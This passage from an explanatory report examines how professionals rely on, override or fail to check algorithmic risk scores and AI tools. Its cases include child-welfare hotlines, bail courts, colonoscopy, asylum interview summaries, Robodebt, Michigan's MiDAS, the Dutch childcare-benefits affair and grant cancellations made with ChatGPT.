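Workers closed about a third of the calls labelled mandatory, even though closing one required a supervisor's approval. They were more likely to reject a label when it was wrong. Their choices matched the corrected scores, which they never saw, more closely than the scores on their screens. Families who should have been labelled mandatory had about the same chance of an investigation whatever score the worker saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

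These results are strong evidence that the workers didn't simply accept the score, but they don't necessarily show that workers noticed the errors. A worker who listened to the call, looked up the family's history in the county's data system and decided to investigate would be following good practice, and doing the opposite of automation bias, even without realising that the score was too low.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They clearly did so only in the highest band, where they were most likely to need a supervisor's approval to override the score. That is odd if the effort of overriding held them back in the other bands. Fear of blame could explain part of the pattern, because a worker who ignores a child in danger may face serious consequences, while a family investigated unnecessarily has little power to hold her to account. But that fear should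 have been strongest in the highest band, where workers did correct the scores.

Workers would have investigated some of the falsely labelled calls anyway, so they over-relied on fewer than 57% of the false labels. They investigated about 45% of all calls. Before the tool existed, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for a mandatory label. Most of the errors were small, so without the tool, the investigation rate for falsely labelled families would probably have been between these two figures. If so, the false label led to at most about 12 extra investigations per 100 such families.

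A "wrong" score here also means only that it differs from what the tool should have calculated. It may still be right about the family, and a correctly calculated score can miss an abused child. To check the decisions another way, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at what social workers concluded after visiting. The share of investigations that ended without the family receiving services or being connected to an open case fell from 63% before the tool arrived to 56% afterwards. This suggests that the tool helped workers choose which families to investigate, though comparing two periods can't rule out other causes.

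The researchers found little sign that the tool had widened racial gaps. The share of calls leading to an investigation fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among calls that should have carried a mandatory label, the share investigated did not seem to depend on how poor the neighbourhood was.

The fault did not change how busy the workers were or how long a check took, so it cannot show whether effort mattered. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it may have helped that workers could still see the underlying records and had time to inspect them, and that they had learned the job before the tool arrived. A new worker who had always seen a score with each call might have done worse.

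### Judges who depart from the score

Many American courts give judges a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Supporters expected the scores to lead judges to jail far fewer people. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe one evaluation that found no effect on jailing and another that found a much smaller fall than supporters expected, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the recommendations.

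*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) reports a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment in some randomly chosen cases but not in others. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Random assignment makes this better evidence of the tool's influence than an agreement rate, because a judge and a tool can agree in 90% of cases even if the tool changed none of the decisions. A tool that changes few decisions cannot cause much over-reliance.

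Judges may also override the score more often for some groups than for others. In a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants widened after the state introduced a risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

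Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of every 100 white defendants and 80 of every 100 Black defendants. If judges override 10% of those recommendations for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants, they release 72 white defendants and 64 Black ones. The gap of eight comes from the judges' overrides. In this case, Black defendants would be better off if judges relied on the tool more.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) makes the broadest case against overriding. The researchers estimated how accurate bail judges were when they overrode an algorithm. This is hard to measure because courts can see whether released defendants miss a hearing or are arrested again, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Using a statistical method they developed to deal with these missing outcomes, the researchers found that 90%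 of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and the study found signs that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. A court that banned overrides would get better decisions from most judges but lose the good overrides of these few. Identifying these few would be better, but a court would need a lot of data on each judge.

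An override can also look like a mistake when the judge is pursuing a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because young people reoffend more. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. These judges relied too little on the score if reoffending is all that matters, but some of their overrides were justified if blame matters too.

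Overriding a tool does not always make decisions worse, even by the tool's own measure. In a later analysis of the Wisconsin experiment, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that decisions based on the risk assessment alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's. The harm from overriding therefore depends on the tool and the judge, and Angelova's 90% figure may not apply elsewhere.

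Judges can also correct errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on courts in Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly too harsh. The call workers in Allegheny County were better at correcting scores that were too low. A single measure of over-reliance would hide this difference. In Maryland the uncorrected errors tended to benefit the defendant, whereas in Allegheny County they could lead to an unnecessary investigation.

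### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

The call workers in Allegheny County had learned to decide without a score. Some models predict that people lose such skills when a tool does more of a task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss at four centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

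The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the system, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it reflects a real decline in performance, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 than before.

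This may be a consequence of routine use that an override rate would never detect. It is not over-reliance as defined here, because these examinations had no AI output to accept. Someone who gets worse at finding adenomas alone will also be worse at noticing the ones the tool misses, so she could make more omission errors when using it.

However, the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in total after they introduced AI, which could have left doctors more tired or hurried. A heavier workload and a loss of skill would both lower detection, so their effects are hard to separate.

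Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the system to point something out, and searched less actively when it was off. If so, they might recover within a few days of working alone, while a real loss of skill would probably take longer to repair. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to regular periods without AI, keeping caseloads the same, and comparing how many adenomas each group later finds without it.

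## What professionals say in interviews and surveys

Records can show that Polish clerks rarely changed a profile, but researchers have to ask people or watch them work to learn why. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, did both at the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline, where workers had often rejected faulty scores. The researchers interviewed nine call workers, who recommend whether to investigate a family, and four supervisors, who make the final decision. They also watched all nine call workers and two of the supervisors at work and asked them to think aloud.

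### Following a score they doubted

The county had used the tool for about five years, but most of the workers knew very little about how it produced a score. Their training covered how to run the tool, but the county withheld details of how it calculated scores because it worried that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Workers tried to learn more on their own by guessing scores before seeing them, and sometimes by running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. Their guesses were often, but not always, good. One call worker told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score go up. Workers also believed that listing more people raised the score. This was right for parents and alleged perpetrators, but the model gave the number of children a negative weight.

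The professionals distrusted the tool because they did not know how it worked. They still sometimes followed it against their own judgement, so excessive trust cannot fully explain their over-reliance.

One reason was that an internal analytics team monitored how often workers overrode "mandatory" investigation labels and held monthly meetings about it. Nobody knew whether there was an acceptable number of overrides, but some workers thought they had exceeded it in certain months. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". The county's guidelines also strongly encouraged investigating the highest-scoring cases, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues.

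This looks like a real case of the unequal penalties described earlier, in which a worker is penalized more for wrongly overriding the tool than for wrongly following it. But there was also some pressure against investigating. Caseworkers, who had to carry out the investigations, complained about unnecessary ones, and one supervisor closed a case with a middling score of 13 partly to spare them the work.

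Effort also mattered, mainly the effort of overriding the tool rather than checking it. Workers had to write down their reasons for overriding a mandatory label. The tool's designers intended this to make them reflect, but workers found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some said the replies only explained why the score was right. Kawakami and colleagues think workers may sometimes have agreed with a score to avoid this work.

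All four supervisors and some call workers consulted the score when they were unsure. One call worker said they usually followed it more "if you're in a hurry", which fits the effort rule, although the remark comes from only one person.

The two supervisors made 14 decisions in about 90 minutes of observation, or roughly one every six and a half minutes. That speed alone does not show that a tool has replaced careful thought. *Sibyl* (2021) describes child-welfare teams in Colorado who worked without a machine-learning score and decided after one or two minutes of discussion.

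It is also unclear how often the Allegheny workers over-relied on the score, because Kawakami and colleagues did not establish which scores were wrong. The workers mostly judged whether a child was in immediate danger, while the tool predicted outcomes such as removal from home within two years. A high score could therefore be a good prediction even when the worker rightly saw no immediate danger. Even so, a family may have faced an investigation that the worker who had read its case thought unnecessary.

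### Judges, police and call workers who resist

Allegheny workers also had good reasons to reject scores. In one case, the tool had counted the history of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other, which raised the score without showing that the child was in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that workers caught faulty scores by comparing them with information the tool lacked, and these interviews support that.

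Departing from a tool's recommendations can help the people affected. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by some of the same researchers, reports that the workers reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. One worker explained that a prison sentence ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". In Kentucky, by contrast, judges' overrides helped widen the gap between Black and white defendants.

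For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk score for sentencing. She attributes this to organisational factors rather than distrust of algorithms: counties had different habits about pre-sentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had changed the tool after years of opposition, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges.

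Brayne and Christin, in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), found deliberate resistance to predictive tools during fieldwork in a large police department and a criminal court. Staff feared that the tools would erode their skills and let managers watch them more closely, so they dragged their feet and obscured data.

These studies count against the idea that professionals generally defer to software, but not against the idea that they want to save effort. A judge who ignores a score avoids having to read it and work out what it adds, while the caseworker saves effort by accepting her flag. The wish to save effort may therefore lead professionals to under-rely on a tool when they would have to form a judgement anyway, and to over-rely on it when it lets them avoid forming one.

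### Confidence and effort among office workers

Interviews with 13 people cannot show how common a reason is. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Respondents described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 555 of them (59%), for example by checking facts against other sources, editing the output or rewriting a prompt that had given a poor answer.

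People reported critical thinking less often when they were more confident that the AI tool could do the task. The odds were about half as high for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale (a coefficient of −0.69 in a logistic regression). For someone with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on a task, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. People reported critical thinking more often when they were more confident in their own ability, and the odds were about 30% higher for each extra point (a coefficient of 0.26).

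The effort rule predicts this pattern, since both kinds of confidence change how much a person expects to gain from checking. The pattern therefore does not show that misplaced trust, rather than effort, stops people from checking. Lee and colleagues did not measure how accurate the tools or the workers were, so some of the confidence may have been justified. They also note that their analysis does not establish causation.

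Participants' own explanations varied widely.

| Obstacle to critical thinking | Participants who mentioned it (of 319) |
|---|---|
| Trust in or reliance on the tool | 83 |
| Difficulty improving the tool's response | 72 |
| Difficulty inspecting the response, for example through lack of knowledge | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| Using the tool was secondary to the main goal | 14 |
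| Checking was not part of their job | 11 |

People said they believed the tool was good enough almost twice as often as they said they lacked time. But the first row also includes people who doubted their own ability. One person could mention several obstacles, and some who found responses hard to inspect or improve had still tried to do so, so the numbers can't be added up to count the people who failed to check.

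One salesperson had little time to "ponder over the result" because of a daily quota and the fear of losing the job for missing it. Another participant relied on colleagues to check marketing copy, which can be sensible if they do check it.

The most common reason participants gave for thinking critically was to avoid a bad outcome, which 116 of them mentioned. One pharmacist double-checked a professional document because a mistake might lead to suspension.

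Most participants said the tools made thinking easier, but less so for evaluation than for other work. They reported that recalling or finding information took less effort in 72% of the tasks where it was relevant, and more effort in 4%. For evaluation, the figures were 55% and 16%. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the tool's response into the work, and from doing a task to overseeing it. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws said it tended to invent information that agreed with him, so he had to spend time verifying its answers.

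The lawyer's experience suggests why people who use a tool to save time may be tempted not to check its answers. The tool does much of the work of producing an answer, so checking makes up more of the work that remains, and skipping it saves still more time.

### How long social workers check AI notes

Most participants in that survey were not deciding cases. The work of social workers who use AI transcription is closer to a caseworker's, because the tool turns their conversations with families into notes that others may later use to make decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a report on these tools in February 2026. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care, describes interviews with 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, conducted between spring and autumn 2025.

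*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that some social workers checked the output for a few minutes and others for hours, and that it is unclear how well this review works. CASCAIDr similarly describes some people spending an hour checking and others skimming the text and pasting it into the record.

Part of this difference may be reasonable. A note of a short phone call needs less checking than an assessment that could affect where a child lives. A social worker can also compare a note with her own memory of the visit, which is much quicker than replaying the recording. But memory is a poor way to catch omissions. If a mother mentioned a threat once in an hour's conversation and the tool left it out, the social worker may not notice the gap when she reads an otherwise accurate page.

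The institute's report, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, found that social workers took full responsibility for the tools but had very different views of the tools' accuracy and the role of the "human in the loop". *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, reports the institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in case notes.

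The interviews suggest that holding professionals responsible is not enough to make them check carefully, since more than a few social workers skim despite the personal risk. Some may think the tool makes few mistakes, or that nobody will discover one. Others may have too little time. The interviews do not show which of these reasons applies.

Much of the tools' appeal is that they save time. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that social workers were enthusiastic about the tools and that many had already saved time. In the United States, a national survey by the Moritz Center for Societal Impact at the University of Texas found that many social workers used AI to ease their administrative workload, and that they wanted clear ethical standards and better training.

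Whether social workers check the notes a tool writes may depend on how they use the time it saves. CASCAIDr warns that managerial demands can absorb that time. Suppose a tool cuts the time needed to write up a visit from 60 minutes to 10, and a good check takes 30. A social worker who checks properly still saves 20 minutes. But if her manager assigns new cases as though she had saved 50, she has no time left for the check.

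### What people leave out

The Allegheny study shows how self-reports can mislead. One call worker said that the score had never changed their recommendations. Kawakami and colleagues then saw that worker switch from closing a case to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. The worker explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was too low for a mandatory label.

People may also save effort without realizing it, as some participants did in the card experiment by Kool and colleagues. A social worker who never noticed that a sentence was missing cannot report the omission.

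Even when people know why they skipped a check, some reasons are easier to admit than others. Blaming a heavy caseload is less embarrassing than saying the file was boring. Interviews may therefore overstate pressure from employers and understate the wish to avoid work. But staff who fear their managers may keep quiet about that pressure. Kawakami and colleagues left participant labels off some sensitive quotations to keep workers from being identified.

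Survey answers about effort can also be unreliable. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused using less effort overall with using less effort to think critically. A person who gets a good draft in ten seconds may report that it was easy to evaluate because she was pleased with it, even if she didn't evaluate it. Their sample was also young, with about 72% under 35, and included only regular users.

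### Reasons that employers control

Professionals in very different jobs, from Polish job centres to sales, report a lack of time. Employers set the caseloads and quotas, so it is hard to treat this as a personal failing. Poor information about the tool is another recurring problem. Allegheny workers did not know what went into a score, and many office workers could not judge the responses they received. More training might help, but staff will find it harder to recognise a bad score if the county hides how its tool works.

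*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnographic study of an agency in Wisconsin, describes staff using algorithms under legislative and organisational pressure. *Implementing algorithmic decision making tools in child welfare*, a study of two county agencies, found that views of a tool's usefulness depended partly on how the agency introduced it, how staff communicated and each person's role.

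Sincere trust in a tool, self-doubt and the belief that a task is trivial come more from the individual, though employers influence them too. For example, a new caseworker who never hears about successful appeals could easily conclude that the tool's fraud flags are always right.

Fear of scrutiny for overriding is clearest in Allegheny County, so it may be less common elsewhere. An employer could test how much this fear matters, without asking staff about their motives, by having analysts review a random sample of all decisions instead of counting overrides. Staff who had followed scores only to avoid attention should then override more often, while those who trusted the tool or wanted to avoid reading the file would have much less reason to change.

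## Case reports from benefits, asylum and public grants

Public bodies in Australia and Michigan used software to accuse people of owing money, often without an official reading the file. Accusations made this way are not over-reliance as defined here, because no professional accepted the software's output, and training officials better would not have prevented them. In the Dutch, British and federal American cases below, officials still made the decisions, so over-reliance was at least possible.

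### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. The scheme's software typically divided a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and treated any difference from the fortnightly income she had reported as a possible overpayment.

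Suppose a student earns nothing for six months while receiving benefits, then takes a job and earns A$26,000 in the next six. She correctly reports no income for the first 13 fortnights. Averaging her annual income assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. The method works only for people with steady wages all year, so it fails for those who move in and out of work, who are the most likely to need benefits.

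Pay records would have exposed the mistake. Before Robodebt, government staff often requested them from employers, and they still had the legal power to do so under the scheme. Instead, the department wrote to people and asked them to explain the gap, sometimes for work they had done years before. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the department usually calculated their debt from the averaged figure. It went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

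The department claimed that Deanna Amato owed about A$2,750 and took her tax refund. After she went to court, it checked the debt against her actual earnings and reduced it to A$1.48.

The government expected the scheme to save more than A$1 billion, mostly by not doing this work for each person. The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, told the later Royal Commission that she had warned her superiors about false debts. Saving effort therefore explains a good deal about Robodebt, but it was the department saving effort rather than individual caseworkers. A more diligent caseworker could not have restored a check that the scheme's designers had removed.

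Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them paid some A$751 million. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

From 2017, tribunal members ruled against averaged debts. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal, and it kept raising such debts. In November 2019 it conceded in Amato's case that such a debt was unlawful, and in 2020 the government announced refunds. The government settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. Shared equally among 433,000 people, the two sums would come to about A$1,360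 each.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. MiDAS compared people's claims with their employers' wage records and could find someone guilty of fraud without an official reading the claim. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's wages evenly over weeks in which they had not worked. It posted questions to the person's online benefits account, which many people had stopped using once they found a job. If they didn't answer, the system treated that as grounds for finding fraud.

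The agency could have checked by asking the employer for weekly pay records or by phoning the claimant. It did neither, because it had designed the system to make such findings on its own. The state later reviewed the findings, and IEEE Spectrum reported the results in 2018. The system alone had made about 40,000 of the findings, and 85% of those were wrong. Officials had some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong.

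Cases in which an official was involved therefore had about half the error rate of the others. But the two groups may have differed from the start, for example if staff mostly handled cases with stronger evidence. An error rate of 44% is also very high for cases that somebody had supposedly looked at. These cases are the part of the MiDAS affair that most resembles over-reliance, though "some part" could mean anything from a full review to pressing a button.

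Michigan law allowed a penalty of four times the disputed amount, so a person accused of wrongly taking $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state collected these debts from wages and tax refunds. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, more than 1,000 people declared bankruptcy because they could not pay.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded some people over the next few years. Others sued, and in 2024 the state finalised a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people it had wrongly accused. The settlement averaged less than $6,700 per person before legal fees.

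Another Michigan agency now uses an AI tool to review food assistance (SNAP) payments before they go out. Its chief operating officer told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 payments in three months, many more than staff could. He said it had found potential errors in about 1,500 of them, totaling more than $150,000, or about $100 each. The total does not show how many of the suspected errors were real.

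Michigan Public also reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan has asked for the records. One of its attorneys, Phil Mayer, wants to know whether the tool makes mistakes on applications that are complicated or come from people whose first language is not English. He also worries about the state's incentives. A new federal law makes states with payment error rates above 6% pay up to 15% of the cost of benefits, and Michigan's rate was nearly 10%. There is no evidence yet that this tool has wrongly stopped anyone's food assistance. A tool that catches real errors before payment could also spare people a later demand for repayment.

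### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a large share of their childcare costs in advance and later checked whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score the risk that an application was incorrect. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

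Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the Dutch official received no information about why an application had scored so highly. She had to look for a problem without knowing what, if anything, the model had detected. If she found nothing, she could not tell whether the score was wrong or she had missed something, which made the score hard to dismiss. The caseworker with the fraud flag knows what the flag is about, so she can stop once she finds the letter that explains the insurance payout.

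A check of the parents' records would often have shown that the children had attended childcare and that the parents had paid most of their share. An official who found this could still have reclaimed everything, because for years the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. Under this rule, parents could lose the whole year's benefit over a small shortfall or a missing document. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000, and a mother could prove that she had paid only €800 of the remaining €1,000. She could have to repay all €9,000 because of the €200 gap.

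The model therefore probably caused only part of the harm. It influenced whose claims officials examined, and the rule determined how much those parents lost. Investigators also stopped the benefits of hundreds of parents because they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, not because of a score. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, lawmakers and the courts as well as the tax authority. The affair is strong evidence that a biased risk score can direct harsh enforcement at particular groups, but much weaker evidence that officials deferred to the score.

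Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The authority could refuse an affordable payment plan to parents it decided had acted with intent or gross negligence. Some lost homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,000 children of affected parents in care, but this count does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

The highest administrative court supported the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and many waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

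### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Britain's Home Office uses two tools in asylum cases, both built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short summary, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the claimant's country. Caseworkers across the country have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. Neither recommends a decision, but a summary that omits the fact the claim depends on could still mislead a caseworker.

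She can check the summary by reading the transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible Home Office minister, Norris (2026), stated that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding. But the tool's main benefit is that they spend less time on the transcript. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. This implies that the average review fell from about 72 minutes to 49.

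Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, slightly overstates the case in arguing that the tool saves time only insofar as the summary replaces the record. A caseworker who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and some caseworkers in the trial described the summary as a refresher. The 23 minutes saved could come from faster reading, skipped pages or both, and the trial did not record which.

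The trial also provides little evidence about what caseworkers do with a bad summary, because specialists read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found that decisions were of similar quality with and without the tool, which is reassuring only about good summaries. It examined over-reliance by interviewing users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But people can misjudge what influences them, as one call worker in Allegheny County did.

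The designers also made the summary harder to check by not showing where in the transcript each statement came from. They left this out of the trial version to keep the technology simple. A caseworker who doubted one sentence might have to search the whole interview. In the maze experiments, people caught more errors when checking was easier, so adding page references could be an easy way to help caseworkers catch more.

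Specialists have checked few summaries since the national rollout. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, put the share at 0.3% for April to July, or 203 summaries. The investigation relied largely on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The percentage is based on an estimated 70,000 cases processed in those months, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the true share could be higher.

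Of the 203 summaries, 45 (22%) failed a first assessment. Specialists reassessed 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. Both rates are above the trial's 9%, but the standards may have differed. Illingworth reports that a summary now fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score on that alone cannot make it fail. These results might therefore understate the omissions most dangerous to a claimant.

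A small sample can measure a failure rate quite well. If the 203 summaries were selected at random, the 22% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. But checking a sample doesn't protect the claimants outside it. If 15% of 70,000 cases had an unfit summary, the specialists would have found 30 out of about 10,500. For nearly everyone else, the only safeguard is a caseworker who reads the transcript closely enough to notice, apart from routine quality checks on interviews and decisions. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) puts the sampling target for those checks at 2%.

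Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, also describes offices where close reading would be difficult. His inspection ended in December 2025, before the summary tool's national rollout. Of 252 caseworkers who answered the relevant survey questions, 84% thought senior managers prioritised quantity over quality, and fewer than 5% thought their targets were at the right level. Managers raised the targets in July 2025, although none of the main offices was meeting its quality target. Caseworkers who left typically did so after about 11 months, so many of those who remained would have had little experience to help them spot a misleading summary.

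Inspectors found evidence that some Home Office staff had saved effort by using ChatGPT and Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for decision letters and interviews in ways the department did not allow. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these cases. The inspection report does not give the number of cases or establish that any claimant got the wrong decision as a result.

Asylum decisions were also often poor without the summary tool. In the year to October 2025, assessors rated only 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory and 6% both unsatisfactory and wrong. An exhausted caseworker might miss a fact in a long transcript that a good summary would point out. To find out whether the tool improves or worsens decisions, the Home Office would have to compare those made with and without it, including cases with bad summaries.

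No published evidence identifies a claimant whom the Home Office wrongly refused because of a summary. Such cases would be hard to identify because claimants do not see the summaries, and the Home Office does not specifically tell them that it has used AI. Although claimants can correct their interview records, they therefore cannot correct errors in the summaries. Caseworkers can report errors to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If a tenth of 70,000 summaries were unfit, that would be one report for every 1,000 unfit summaries.

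The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Norris wrote in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August his successor had confirmed that testing had stopped. The tool's output should at least be easier to check than the summary, because it provides references and caseworkers are supposed to open the full policy document behind each answer.

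A Home Office spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) responded that trained caseworkers make the decisions and cannot use the tools in isolation, and that the department monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations. The department gave much the same answer to a later report from the campaigners, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. That answer addresses the charge that a machine decides asylum claims, but not the narrower charge that a caseworker may decide from an incomplete account.

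The tools haven't produced an obvious gain in speed either. Open Rights Group calculated that from April 2026 the Home Office made about 42% fewer first decisions a month than a year earlier, and that claimants waited 29% longer on average between interview and decision. Staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain this, so it doesn't show that the tools slowed decisions. But claimants may be bearing the risk of a bad summary without yet getting faster decisions.

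The campaigners want the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Electronic Immigration Network also reports that, according to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, the present use of the tools may be unlawful. The inspector is choosing topics for next year and has asked the group for more information, so any independent inspection would begin long after caseworkers started using the summaries.

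### Grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The cancellation of American humanities grants is a clearer example of officials adopting a tool's outputs, though they may not have done so to save effort. In early 2025, two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body the Trump administration set up to cut spending, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research, museums and films. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that they gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding.

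ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience for visitors. It flagged a study of the plastics industry's influence on local policy and gave no analysis beyond the tag "#DEI". It also flagged a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873, because it had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the classifications wholesale and ended more than 1,400 grants.

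The two staff members already had the grant descriptions and could have checked the outputs against them. At five minutes each, reading all 1,400 would have taken about 117 hours, or a week and a half for two people, which is a small effort compared with the work they were cancelling. Reading would presumably have shown that the plastics study had no clear connection to diversity programmes. The museum grant is less certain, because the question asked whether a grant related "at all" to DEI, and the word "inclusive" arguably did.

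Saving effort can explain why the DOGE staff used ChatGPT instead of reading, and why they accepted answers with no more content than a hashtag. But it does not explain why one of them defended cancelling the grant for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. He testified that the cancellation was correct because the film focused on Jewish cultures and on women's voices. If he had only wanted to avoid reading, he should have admitted a mistake once he learned what the film was about. His defence suggests that he wanted grants of this kind cancelled and that the tool gave him a fast way to find them.

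His testimony is imperfect evidence of his motive in 2025, because people in litigation have a reason to defend what they did. But the wording of the question suggests the same motive. Someone who worried about cancelling the wrong grants would not normally ask whether each one related "at all" to a forbidden subject. The plastics study fits over-reliance quite well, since the output was apparently wrong and reading the description could have shown it. For the Colfax and Holocaust films, the fault lay in the officials' request, since the output gave them what they had asked for.

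Page references, more time and training in ChatGPT's weaknesses might have saved the plastics study, but they would have done little for the Colfax documentary, because a more careful official with the same aim could have read the description and cancelled the grant anyway. Robodebt was similar in that the government had a savings target that correct debts alone might not have met.

The grant recipients won in court in May 2026. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by ending grants because of the ideas they expressed. The judge also found that it had violated equal protection by cancelling other grants because they mentioned a race or gender. The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had given "context" and had not tainted the final decisions. The court rejected this defence and ruled that "those classifications are the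 Government's own for constitutional purposes", because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

The ChatGPT records made the case easier to prove. Ascher notes that evidence of discrimination this explicit is extremely rare in constitutional cases. These officials left the question and the answers in writing, whereas an official who reads a description and cancels the grant may leave no record of her reasons. The ruling relied on DOGE's control of the question, so blaming the tool could have worked better for an official who had only received a flag from a system that others had designed.

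### How the harm reaches people

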